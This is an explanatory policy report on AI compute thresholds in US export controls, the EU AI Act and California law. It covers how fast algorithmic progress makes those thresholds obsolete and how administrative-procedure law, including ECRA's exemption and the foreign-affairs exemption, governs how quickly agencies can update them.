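# How fast export-control agencies and notice-and-comment regulators can make and update compute rules

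## Compute thresholds and the two ways an agency can make a rule

A compute threshold is a level of computing power above which a legal duty or licence requirement applies. US export controls, US state law and the European Union's AI Act now include such thresholds. The US export thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. In this report, a domestic AI safety regulator is a federal body, existing or proposed, that would regulate AI development inside the country on safety grounds. It would also need thresholds, but would normally have to make them by a longer procedure.

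Regulators use compute because they can measure it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) note that a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify the figure. Compute also rises with cost, so small firms mostly fall below the threshold. They acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for risk, so a threshold will include some harmless models and miss some harmful ones. They would therefore use it to determine which developers must notify the government and test their models, and would choose safeguards after closer examination. They want regulators to keep updating the threshold, though they say it isn't obvious whether it should go up or down.

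### What the numbers count

The export rules score a single chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step in running a neural network, is one multiplication followed by one addition, so the factor of 2 counts it as two operations. The formula also multiplies by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. If halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, its TPP stays the same.

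Nvidia's A100, an older data-center chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Heim and Koessler. That is 156 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023. BIS also considers performance density (roughly, TPP per unit of chip area), which the October 2023 rule introduced in place of the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

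Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, whereas TPP is a speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running at full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Ten thousand A100s would have to run at that speed for about a year to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models.

Rule-makers must also decide which operations count towards the total. The California definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A recital of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run ("pre-training"). They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1%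 to the total when they wrote in 2024. Downstream developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so the total would have to be re-measured each time. However, Heim and Koessler also report estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A regulator could therefore tighten or loosen a threshold considerably by redefining what counts towards it, without changing the number.

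The newest export threshold applies to the computing power in one data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed at companies that rent abroad the computing power they may not import. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives such companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits the figure to TechCrunch. BIS adds together the chips in separate buildings if the sites work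 as one pooled resource, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

A cluster of exactly 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, doing 16-bit arithmetic at full rated speed, performs 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. It would take a little over four years to reach 10^26 operations and about five months to reach 10^25, the EU's threshold. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so they would take longer.

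### Which thresholds stand in late 2026

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules: single chip | 4,800 TPP (main limit, as set in October 2023), with further limits on performance density | BIS, by rule | Yes |
| US export rules: remote access to data centers | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | BIS, by rule | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule: exception for small orders | Up to 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year | BIS, by rule | No; BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026 |
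| US Executive Order 14110: reporting by developers | More than 10^26 training operations | The President | No; revoked in January 2025 |
| California's frontier-model law | More than 10^26 training operations | The state legislature | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 training operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | The European Commission, by delegated act | Yes |

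BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the small-order exception in the table. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026, so the thresholds stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the announcement.

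### Proposing first, or binding first

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how US federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. Its default procedure is notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may submit written comments, often for 30 to 60 days. The agency reads the comments, answers the significant ones and decides what to change. It then publishes the final rule with its reasons. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

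Two rulemakings from November 2026 show the start and end of this procedure. On 13 November the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed new rules on how companies disclose executive pay, with comments due on 19 January 2027, as National Law Review's *Securities and Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026) reports. Companies do not have to change anything yet. On 3 November the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a domestic safety regulator, published a final rule on contested licensing hearings, which applies to proceedings noticed from 3 December. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the commission dropped parts of its proposal, including limits on representation by non-lawyers, so nobody ever had to comply with those parts.

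An interim final rule takes legal effect without a prior proposal, and the agency asks for comments afterwards. BIS made its remote-access rule this way, announcing it on 15 November 2026 and making it binding on publication four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027. The executive-pay proposal has the same comment deadline, but exporters must comply with the chip rule during the comment period.

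The same words therefore mean different things under the two procedures:

- **Effective** means legally binding in both. A notice-and-comment rule gets there weeks after publication of the final text. An interim final rule can be effective on publication or even before it: BIS's chip rules of December 2024 took effect on 2 December and reached the Federal Register on 5 December, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) reports.
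- **Comment period** means the time for objecting to a proposal in one case and to a law already in force in the other.
- **Final** describes, in ordinary rulemaking, the text the agency settles on after hearing objections. An interim final rule is "final" in that it binds like any other rule. It is "interim" in that the agency has invited comments and may revise it, though it may also leave the text alone.

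A rule can take effect before all of its duties apply. The December 2024 rules gave companies until 31 December to comply for certain items. Under the remote-access rule, shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old terms, and data centers that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. An agency that issues a rule without proposing it first can still give people time to adjust, but it decides how much time before hearing from them.

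### Review by the White House and by the courts

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget, reviews both kinds of rule if they count as "significant" under Executive Order 12866. It generally has up to 90 days, which it can shorten or extend, and outside parties may ask to meet its staff during the review. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed changes to its procedures for evaluating chemical risks in September 2025 and sent the final version to OIRA on 4 November 2026, where it was still pending later that month. A significant rule made by notice and comment ordinarily goes to OIRA twice, as a proposal and again as a final rule, while an interim final rule goes once.

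OIRA review comes from an executive order, so an exemption from the APA does not remove the requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, was an interim final rule, but its Federal Register entry lists it as significant. One day after publishing it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published another interim final rule, on the checks that chip foundries must make on their customers, and classified it as not significant.

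Other departments can also help write a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The four days from announcement to legal effect are therefore only the last part of the process. BIS said in May 2025 that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and the replacement took another eighteen months, a delay not caused by a public comment period.

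Once a rule is final, the APA lets a person or company harmed by it ask a federal court to set it aside. The judges ask whether the agency had authority under its statute, followed the required procedure, and gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence it had. If the explanation fails, the rule is "arbitrary and capricious", and the court can strike it down or send it back to the agency. An agency that expects a lawsuit therefore has good reason to write long, careful answers to comments before it finishes the rule. Courts do intervene on technical rules. In September 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected key parts of the EPA's approach to judging chemical risks, and the agency's 2024 procedures now conflict with the court's reading of the statute.

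### Why BIS can skip these steps

BIS relies chiefly on its own statute to skip notice and comment. That statute, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, gives BIS most of its authority. One of its provisions, codified as *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts the functions BIS carries out under the act from most of the APA, with two narrow exceptions. BIS also invokes the APA's foreign-affairs exemption, which people often cite to explain the agency's freedom and which covers rules involving a military or foreign affairs function. In the foundry rule, BIS wrote that the ECRA provision "on its own provides sufficient authority" to skip notice and comment, and it cited foreign affairs as an independent ground, though it still accepted comments.

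The foreign-affairs clause and the ECRA provision both remove the duty to propose a rule and take comments, but only the ECRA provision also removes court review. Under that provision, BIS must still tell two congressional committees in advance about proposed amendments to the export regulations. As BIS noted in the foundry rule, skipping the proposal also means it does not have to analyze effects on small businesses, an analysis that many other rules require.

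The remote-access rule shows what companies might lose when BIS makes a rule without taking comments first. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale, a law firm with clients in the field, doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. If a domestic regulator had made the rule, companies could have raised that doubt before the rule took effect and then challenged it in court under the APA. With BIS, companies comment after the rule takes effect, and they largely cannot sue under the APA.

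The exemption clearly shortens the legal process for turning a decision into a binding threshold. It is less clear whether this keeps compute thresholds more current in practice, because BIS can also take eighteen months to decide. It is also unclear whether any gain is worth the mistakes and doubtful claims of authority that commenters and courts might have caught.

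## How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

A regulator who sets a threshold at 10^26 training operations expects that models of that size may have capabilities worth examining. Developers then learn to reach the same capabilities with less compute. Researchers call this an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability obtained from a given amount of compute. If it improves by a factor g each year, a threshold T that is meant to keep catching the same capability must fall after t years to:

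T / g^t

At g = 3, a developer needs a third of the original compute after one year and a ninth after two. The table below starts from a threshold of 10^26 and shows where it should be after 3 months, 18 months (the time BIS took to replace the AI Diffusion Rule) and 48 months (one presidential term).

| Delay | Fall needed at g = 3 | Threshold at g = 3 | Fall needed at g = 6 | Threshold at g = 6 |
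|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 7.6 × 10^25 | 1.6-fold | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| 18 months | 5.2-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 15-fold | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 48 months | 81-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1,296-fold | 7.7 × 10^22 |

A three-month delay hardly matters, because changing the rules on what counts towards the total could shift the right threshold by more. After 18 months, a developer could train the kind of model the regulator had in mind with between a fifth and a fifteenth of the threshold, and would have no obligations under the rule. After four years, the threshold is two or three orders of magnitude too high.

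The same formula gives the interval between updates. A regulator who can tolerate being wrong by a factor of two must revise the threshold about every 8 months at g = 3 and every 5 months at g = 6. For a factor of ten, the intervals are about 25 and 15 months. The larger tolerance is probably the fairer test, since legislators have mostly chosen whole powers of ten and nobody claims to know the right threshold more precisely than that.

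### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The usual figure of about 3 for g comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, and fitted equations to separate the effect of better training methods from that of larger models and more data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The study covers only pre-training.

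*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a later estimate of g, about 6. Individual benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) soon become too easy to tell new models apart, so the paper combines 38 of them to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then isolates the effect of compute using three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes of model by the same recipe within each generation. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models gained 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

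This result depends heavily on the 0.168, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 generation alone implies g = 4, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but have no strong reason to drop it, and they give an overall range of 1 to 50 for g. Their central estimate rises to about 9 when they follow the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

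*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, gives the highest estimate. It fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used their training compute most efficiently, and finds progress by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It uses newer models than the 2024 estimate and, unlike that estimate, includes gains made after pre-training. "Catch-up" progress concerns how little compute a follower needs to match what a leader has already done. This is arguably what a regulator should care about, because a threshold has to block the route to a dangerous capability that takes the least compute. At g = 16 the threshold would have to fall 64-fold in 18 months, and at g = 60 about 465-fold.

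The figure of 60 is probably too high. Newer models may be tuned to well-known benchmarks, or their training data may have included the questions. Many also reason at length before answering, which uses more compute each time someone runs the model and offsets part of the saving in training compute.

Other work suggests that g has no single value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, though partly by extrapolation. Developers switched from an older network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and rebalanced model size against the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scale, so much of the measured progress may have come from the growth of compute itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates from this research that improvements that work equally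 well at every scale totaled only 2.6-fold over 2012–2023, or about 9% a year.

If that's right, efficiency improves faster at the frontier than among small models, so a threshold falls more slowly as it gets lower. The formula assumes a constant rate, so the four-year figures in the table are the least reliable, particularly the one at g = 6, where the threshold ends up more than a thousand times below its starting point.

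Several estimates cluster around 3 or 4 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 8-month halving time alongside a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and a figure of about 3 from the falling price of using open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last figure measures the price of running models rather than the compute needed to train them. Tadepalli gives it half the weight in his own average, which comes to about 2.5 a year, because he is interested in the cost of running AI systems. A regulator with a threshold on training compute should give the price-based figure much less weight.

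In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. But it warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that better training data, rather than better algorithms, explains most of the gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Planning for 3 to 6 times a year therefore seems reasonable, but a regulator who does so should still expect to be surprised, more likely by a faster rate than a slower one if catch-up progress is what matters.

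### Whether the number should fall or rise

A regulator that wants to cover only the leading developers, rather than follow a fixed capability, has to keep raising the compute threshold because the leaders keep training larger models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the past decade, with compute per dollar growing about 1.5-fold a year and investment in computing hardware about 2.5-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year.

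If frontier compute grows 4-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise to 8 × 10^26 after 18 months to keep its position relative to the frontier. To track a fixed level of capability at g = 3, it would instead have to fall to 1.9 × 10^25. Two regulators who started with the same threshold and updated it perfectly, one for each purpose, would be about 40-fold apart after 18 months. The choice of purpose therefore affects the threshold more than the choice between g = 3 and g = 6.

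A fixed threshold gradually covers smaller developers. If compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, the cost of a 10^26-operation training run falls by a third each year, reaching about a fifth of the original cost after four years. A rule written for a few very rich companies would then apply to many others.

Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, but they treat the rate of progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, because other things affect the risk from a given capability. AI may turn out to help defenders more than attackers, for example in computer security, and society may get better at coping with misuse. If so, the threshold could fall more slowly, stay the same or rise. Regulators also chose the present thresholds as a precaution, when they knew little about the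 risks, so they would have reason to raise them if models above them prove harmless. The burden of regulation is another reason for a higher threshold, since a regulator that keeps lowering it to cover the same capability will eventually be supervising startups and university groups.

The EU's AI Act gives reasons both to raise and to lower its compute threshold. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean a moving group of models, so the threshold of 10^25 operations would have to move with the frontier. But the Commission must also update the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements would normally be a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler think the mention of hardware efficiency may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper computing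 lets more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 operations but doesn't change what that model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that one group of researchers has recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

It is clearer which way a threshold should move if it is a ban. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a regime that would prohibit all training above a certain amount of compute. Once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below that amount, the regulator has to lower it, whatever the effect on smaller developers. Barnett, who works at MIRI, expects compute-based governance to become infeasible at some point if algorithmic progress continues, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model. An outdated reporting threshold is a lesser problem, since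 it leaves the government without information about some models or creates unnecessary paperwork.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to examine thresholds "at least every couple of months". Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest revisiting thresholds and counting standards quarterly or twice a year. Neither schedule requires changing the threshold at every review, so an agency could examine the evidence every two months and amend the rule every year or two. If a tenfold error is tolerable, that would mostly be enough for g between 3 and 6, but not at MIRI's rates, where a tenfold error builds up in 7 to 10 months.

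### The case against thresholds

Heim and Koessler report that Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a questionable proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. The table suggests that Hooker is right about obsolescence for any threshold left unchanged for several years. A regulator can address this by updating the threshold more often or by using one that adjusts by formula. But if compute is a poor proxy for risk, frequent updates will still produce poor thresholds.

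Heim and Koessler reply that a rough match between compute and risk is good enough when a threshold is used only as a first filter, with testing afterwards. This is a good answer for reporting rules, but it is less convincing for a threshold that directly triggers expensive duties or a prohibition.

Regulators could also set the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for algorithmic progress. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to match the model's performance using older methods. In principle, such a threshold would not need to fall as algorithms improve. But regulators would have to choose a performance test, and researchers do not agree on which test to use or when in a model's development to apply it. The developer would know the result only after training, and might have to reveal commercial secrets for anyone else to check it. Heim and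 Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now.

### What no new number repairs

Wherever the threshold is set, it leaves some gaps, including compute used at inference, when a trained model is running. Reasoning models improve their answers by running for longer, and the training total doesn't include that compute. A model trained with less compute than the threshold can therefore become more capable later if someone uses more compute to run it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If dangerous results required a great deal of inference compute, they might still be possible only in large data centers. A government could monitor those data centers, but a threshold for training compute wouldn't cover this use of them.

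Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", creates another gap. The student can take little compute to train because it learns from a teacher that has already been trained. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which it partly learned. Lowering the threshold would cover some student models, but also many harmless small ones. A better remedy is to count the teacher's compute too. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines do this, while guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets developers leave it out.

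Even under the stricter count, Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute behind models that anyone can already download for free, partly because records of how those models were made are often poor. They would consider an exception for models that the same developer had released recently, say in the previous six months, so that a company could not publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the compute already used. A company that starts from another developer's open model would still count only the compute it uses itself.

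A modest amount of further training (fine-tuning) can substantially change a capable model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for further development of models it already covered. Heim and Koessler suggest a cruder precaution, in which the regulator could leave a safety margin of about tenfold for improvements after pre-training. If ordinary algorithmic progress is threefold a year (g = 3), it would use up a tenfold margin in about two years.

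A regulator may also not know which models its threshold covers. In 2026, developers of closed models mostly do not publish their training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, relying on Epoch's figures, says only that the largest training runs have "likely" exceeded 10^26 operations. Ansari notes that the EU's rule and the revoked US executive order both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them. An agency that wants to raise its threshold to 3 × 10^26 may therefore not know how many developers the rule would stop covering. It would need reporting requirements or good outside estimates before it could make a well-supported change.

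### A fixed total of chip performance

Hardware thresholds age differently. BIS's remote-access rule set its limit at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP without saying how many chips that is. An article in the National Law Review (2026) gives approximate conversions:

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
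| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

These are the article's own estimates, based on the manufacturers' performance claims. The limit is equivalent to 95 servers with eight H100s each, or four racks with 72 B300s each.

As chips improve, a fixed limit on aggregate TPP allows fewer of them but the same amount of computing. BIS therefore doesn't have to revise the limit when Nvidia releases a faster chip, as it would if the limit were 750 chips of any kind. For example, in January 2025 the White House described the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of 26,900,000 TPP as roughly 1,700 advanced chips, but it would allow only about 500 B300s. Such a limit also covers inference, because it is based on the chips' performance, regardless of how a data center uses them.

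Algorithmic progress still weakens the limit over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), then after 18 months a cluster exactly at the limit would need only about ten months, instead of four years, to train a model that matches one trained with 10^26 operations today. At g = 6, it would need three and a half months. To keep denying restricted companies a particular capability, BIS has to lower the limit as algorithms improve.

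Growth in computing has the opposite effect, as it does for training thresholds. A rack of 72 B300s has 1.5 times the TPP of a rack of 72 B200s. After three more improvements of that size, a single rack would exceed 12,000,000 TPP, and exporters would need licences for data centers that gave restricted companies access to ordinary amounts of equipment. BIS would then have to decide whether to keep examining all those sales.

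The limit on individual chips also goes out of date. BIS set its main limit at 4,800 TPP in 2023, and a B300 has about eleven times that, so a buyer confined to chips below the limit falls further behind the best hardware each year. But manufacturers can design chips just under the limit, and buyers can combine large numbers of weaker chips. Algorithmic progress also makes each of those chips more useful, even if the limit never changes.

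## Which compute rules may skip notice and comment

BIS can replace an outdated chip limit without first proposing the new one, but only because the statute it uses allows this. Under a different statute, it would have to publish a proposal and take comments. How fast an agency can update a compute threshold therefore depends first on which statute authorizes it to set one.

### The exemption in export-control law

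ECRA's exemption takes up one sentence of the U.S. Code, at 50 U.S.C. 4821(a). Apart from two exceptions, "the functions exercised under this subchapter shall not be subject to" a list of sections in title 5, which contains the APA. The list covers nearly the whole act:

| Sections | What they contain | What BIS can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| 551 | Definitions of terms such as "agency" and "rule" | (These impose no duty of their own) |
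| 553 | Rulemaking: the proposal, the comments, the statement of reasons and the 30-day wait | Issue a binding rule at once |
| 554–557 | Procedure in individual cases, including formal hearings | Decide a licence application without a formal hearing |
| 558–559 | Limits on sanctions, rules for licensing, and how the APA fits with other statutes | Follow ECRA's own licensing procedures |
| 701–706 | Review by the courts | Act with little risk of an APA lawsuit |

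The two exceptions concern the hearing a company can have before the government imposes a civil penalty. The list also leaves out section 552, which contains the Freedom of Information Act. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue 2026) points out that this act requires agencies to publish their substantive rules of general applicability. BIS can therefore issue a rule without proposing it first, but it still has to publish the rule.

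The words "under this subchapter" limit the exemption to ECRA's export-control provisions, so it doesn't cover rules that BIS issues under other statutes. BIS's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services restricts imports of Chinese technology under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*, a former official says that IEEPA has no exemption from the APA. The office published a proposal to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars in September 2024 and a final rule in January 2025.

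### What Congress dropped in 2018, and what it kept

Long before ECRA, Congress had exempted export controls from exactly the same parts of the APA in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, a section of the Export Administration Act of 1979. But the section also stated Congress's intent that, "to the extent practicable", the agency should propose its export regulations and give the public a meaningful chance to comment before they took effect. If a regulation had to take effect immediately, Congress wanted the agency to take comments afterwards, consider them fully and reissue the regulation in final form.

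Companies could do little to enforce this, because the same section excluded APA lawsuits. But the statement gave them and members of Congress a standard to cite when the agency left an interim rule in place for years. ECRA's section on administrative procedure has no such statement. BIS often invites comments on its chip rules anyway, but it can choose not to. In January 2026, BIS issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* as a final rule without first proposing it.

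The 1979 act lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the export regulations in force under IEEPA until Congress passed ECRA in 2018. During that time BIS had no exemption of its own, so it relied mainly on the APA's foreign-affairs exemption to skip notice and comment. This is probably one reason people still cite that exemption to explain why BIS can skip the process, though the agency no longer depends on it.

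ECRA contains two limits of its own. The first is advance notice to Congress. The notice goes to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee and must explain the change's intent and rationale. The provision sets no minimum period between the notice and the rule, and the committees have no power to block the rule. A committee that opposes the change can hold hearings or draft a bill, but BIS can update a threshold in the meantime.

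The second limit, in 50 U.S.C. 4817, applies when the government identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Several departments identify these technologies together, and Congress required their process to include notice and comment. AI technology could plainly qualify, since BIS included it in November 2018 among 14 categories of technology on which it sought public comments. However, the requirement applies only to this process, and BIS made its chip rules under its general ECRA powers. It can therefore change the 4,800 TPP threshold, or the 12,000,000 threshold for aggregate TPP, without a comment period. The requirement matters more when BIS wants to use section 4817 to control a technology for the first time.

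### The foreign-affairs exemption

Any agency can use the APA's own exemption, which frees a rule from section 553 to the extent that the rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function". Unlike ECRA, this exemption leaves the agency open to a lawsuit, and a court may set the rule aside if it decides that the exemption did not apply.

Congress meant the foreign affairs exemption to be narrow. The Attorney General's 1947 manual on the APA, which Donohue quotes, warned that foreign affairs functions were "not to be loosely interpreted to mean any function extending beyond the borders". It limited the term to matters affecting relations with other governments, where following the APA's procedure would "clearly provoke definitely undesirable international consequences".

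That phrase comes from the congressional reports on the APA, and courts have made it one of two tests. Under this consequences test, the government must show that taking comments would cause harm abroad. Under the other test, which comes from the House report, the rule must "clearly and directly" involve a foreign affairs function. Donohue finds that courts alternate between the two. Migala (2024), in a history of the exemption, also finds that courts diverge, and thinks that even the exemption's traditional uses are now at risk.

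These cases, most of them from Donohue's survey, show how the tests work:

| Case | Rule | Test | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yassini v. Crosland (1980) | Immigration directive on Iranians during the hostage crisis | Consequences | Yes |
| Mast Industries v. Regan (1984) | Customs rules for goods limited by bilateral agreements | Clearly and directly | Yes |
| Zhang v. Slattery (1995) | Asylum for people fleeing China's one-child policy | Consequences | No |
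| Rajah v. Mukasey (2008) | Registration of certain foreign men after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Consequences | Yes |
| Washington v. Department of State (2020) | Export rules on 3D-printed guns | Consequences | No |
| E.B. v. Department of State (2022) | Passport requirement for the visa lottery | Clearly and directly | No |
| Section 301 Cases (2022) | Tariffs on Chinese goods | Mainly consequences | No |

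The government has won and lost under both tests, so the choice between them doesn't explain the results. It did better when the rule carried out an international agreement or responded to a crisis with a foreign country or foreign terrorists. It lost when its main argument was that the subject related to foreigners or ongoing negotiations.

In Rajah, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave three reasons for exempting the registration program from notice and comment. The government might have to reveal intelligence to explain why it regarded some countries' citizens as a threat. A public debate on the question could damage relations with those countries. Notice and comment would also be slow, which would make it harder to collect intelligence and prepare for an attack. In Zhang, the same court found no evidence that taking comments would have done any harm, and noted that a national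 debate on the question had already gone on for more than six months.

The E.B. case shows why the tests remain in dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the State Department had required a passport from anyone who entered the diversity visa lottery, and the plaintiffs could not afford one just to apply. The court rejected the consequences test, partly because the APA's good-cause exception already lets an agency skip comments when they would do harm, so a foreign-affairs exemption that required proof of harm would add nothing. The court instead asked whether the rule clearly and directly involved foreign affairs, decided that it did not, and struck it down.

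The case on 3D-printed guns is the closest to compute rules, because it concerned export controls. In 2018 the State Department agreed to let people publish computer files for printing guns, and in 2020 it and the Commerce Department issued rules that would move control of such files to Commerce. A district court in Washington State found no evidence that taking comments would have provoked undesirable consequences abroad. An appeals court later lifted the district court's order, because Congress had barred APA review of the two departments' rules. An export agency can therefore keep its rule even after a court rejects its foreign-affairs argument, if its own statute bars APA review.

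Even without ECRA, BIS would have a reasonable case for skipping notice and comment on its China chip rules. A proposal would have to explain publicly why the government regards Chinese companies' computing power as a threat, a problem similar to the first two raised in Rajah. It could also give buyers time to stock up before a lower limit took effect. In 1985 the Federal Circuit accepted a similar argument about textile quotas, finding that advance notice would worsen the market disruption the quotas were meant to address. The case would be weaker for a global licensing system like the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered many friendly countries and mostly concerned private trade. ECRA spares BIS from having to justify skipping notice and comment on the facts of each rule.

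In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended that Congress repeal the exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. The proposal would have kept a narrower exemption for matters the government had classified as secret, and agencies could still have claimed good cause in urgent cases. Congress has not adopted the recommendation.

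### The Secretary of State's determination of 2025

Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to expand the exemption in a determination published in the Federal Register (2025) on 14 March. He determined that "all efforts, conducted by any agency of the federal government" to control the movement of people across US borders, and the transfer of goods, services, data and technology, are foreign affairs functions under the APA. Taken literally, this would cover every export rule, most tariffs and much of immigration law. It would also cover a rule on sending model weights abroad or selling computing services to foreign customers.

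A Secretary of State probably cannot decide for the courts which rules fall under the foreign affairs exemption. Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, expect judges to keep reading the exemption narrowly. They note that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright requires courts to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to agencies. They also explain that an administration would want to avoid the APA because courts set aside 192 of the 246 agency actions they reviewed from the first Trump administration, mostly for faulty procedure or reasoning. But people tend to sue over an agency's most questionable actions, so the figure doesn't mean that most rules would fail.

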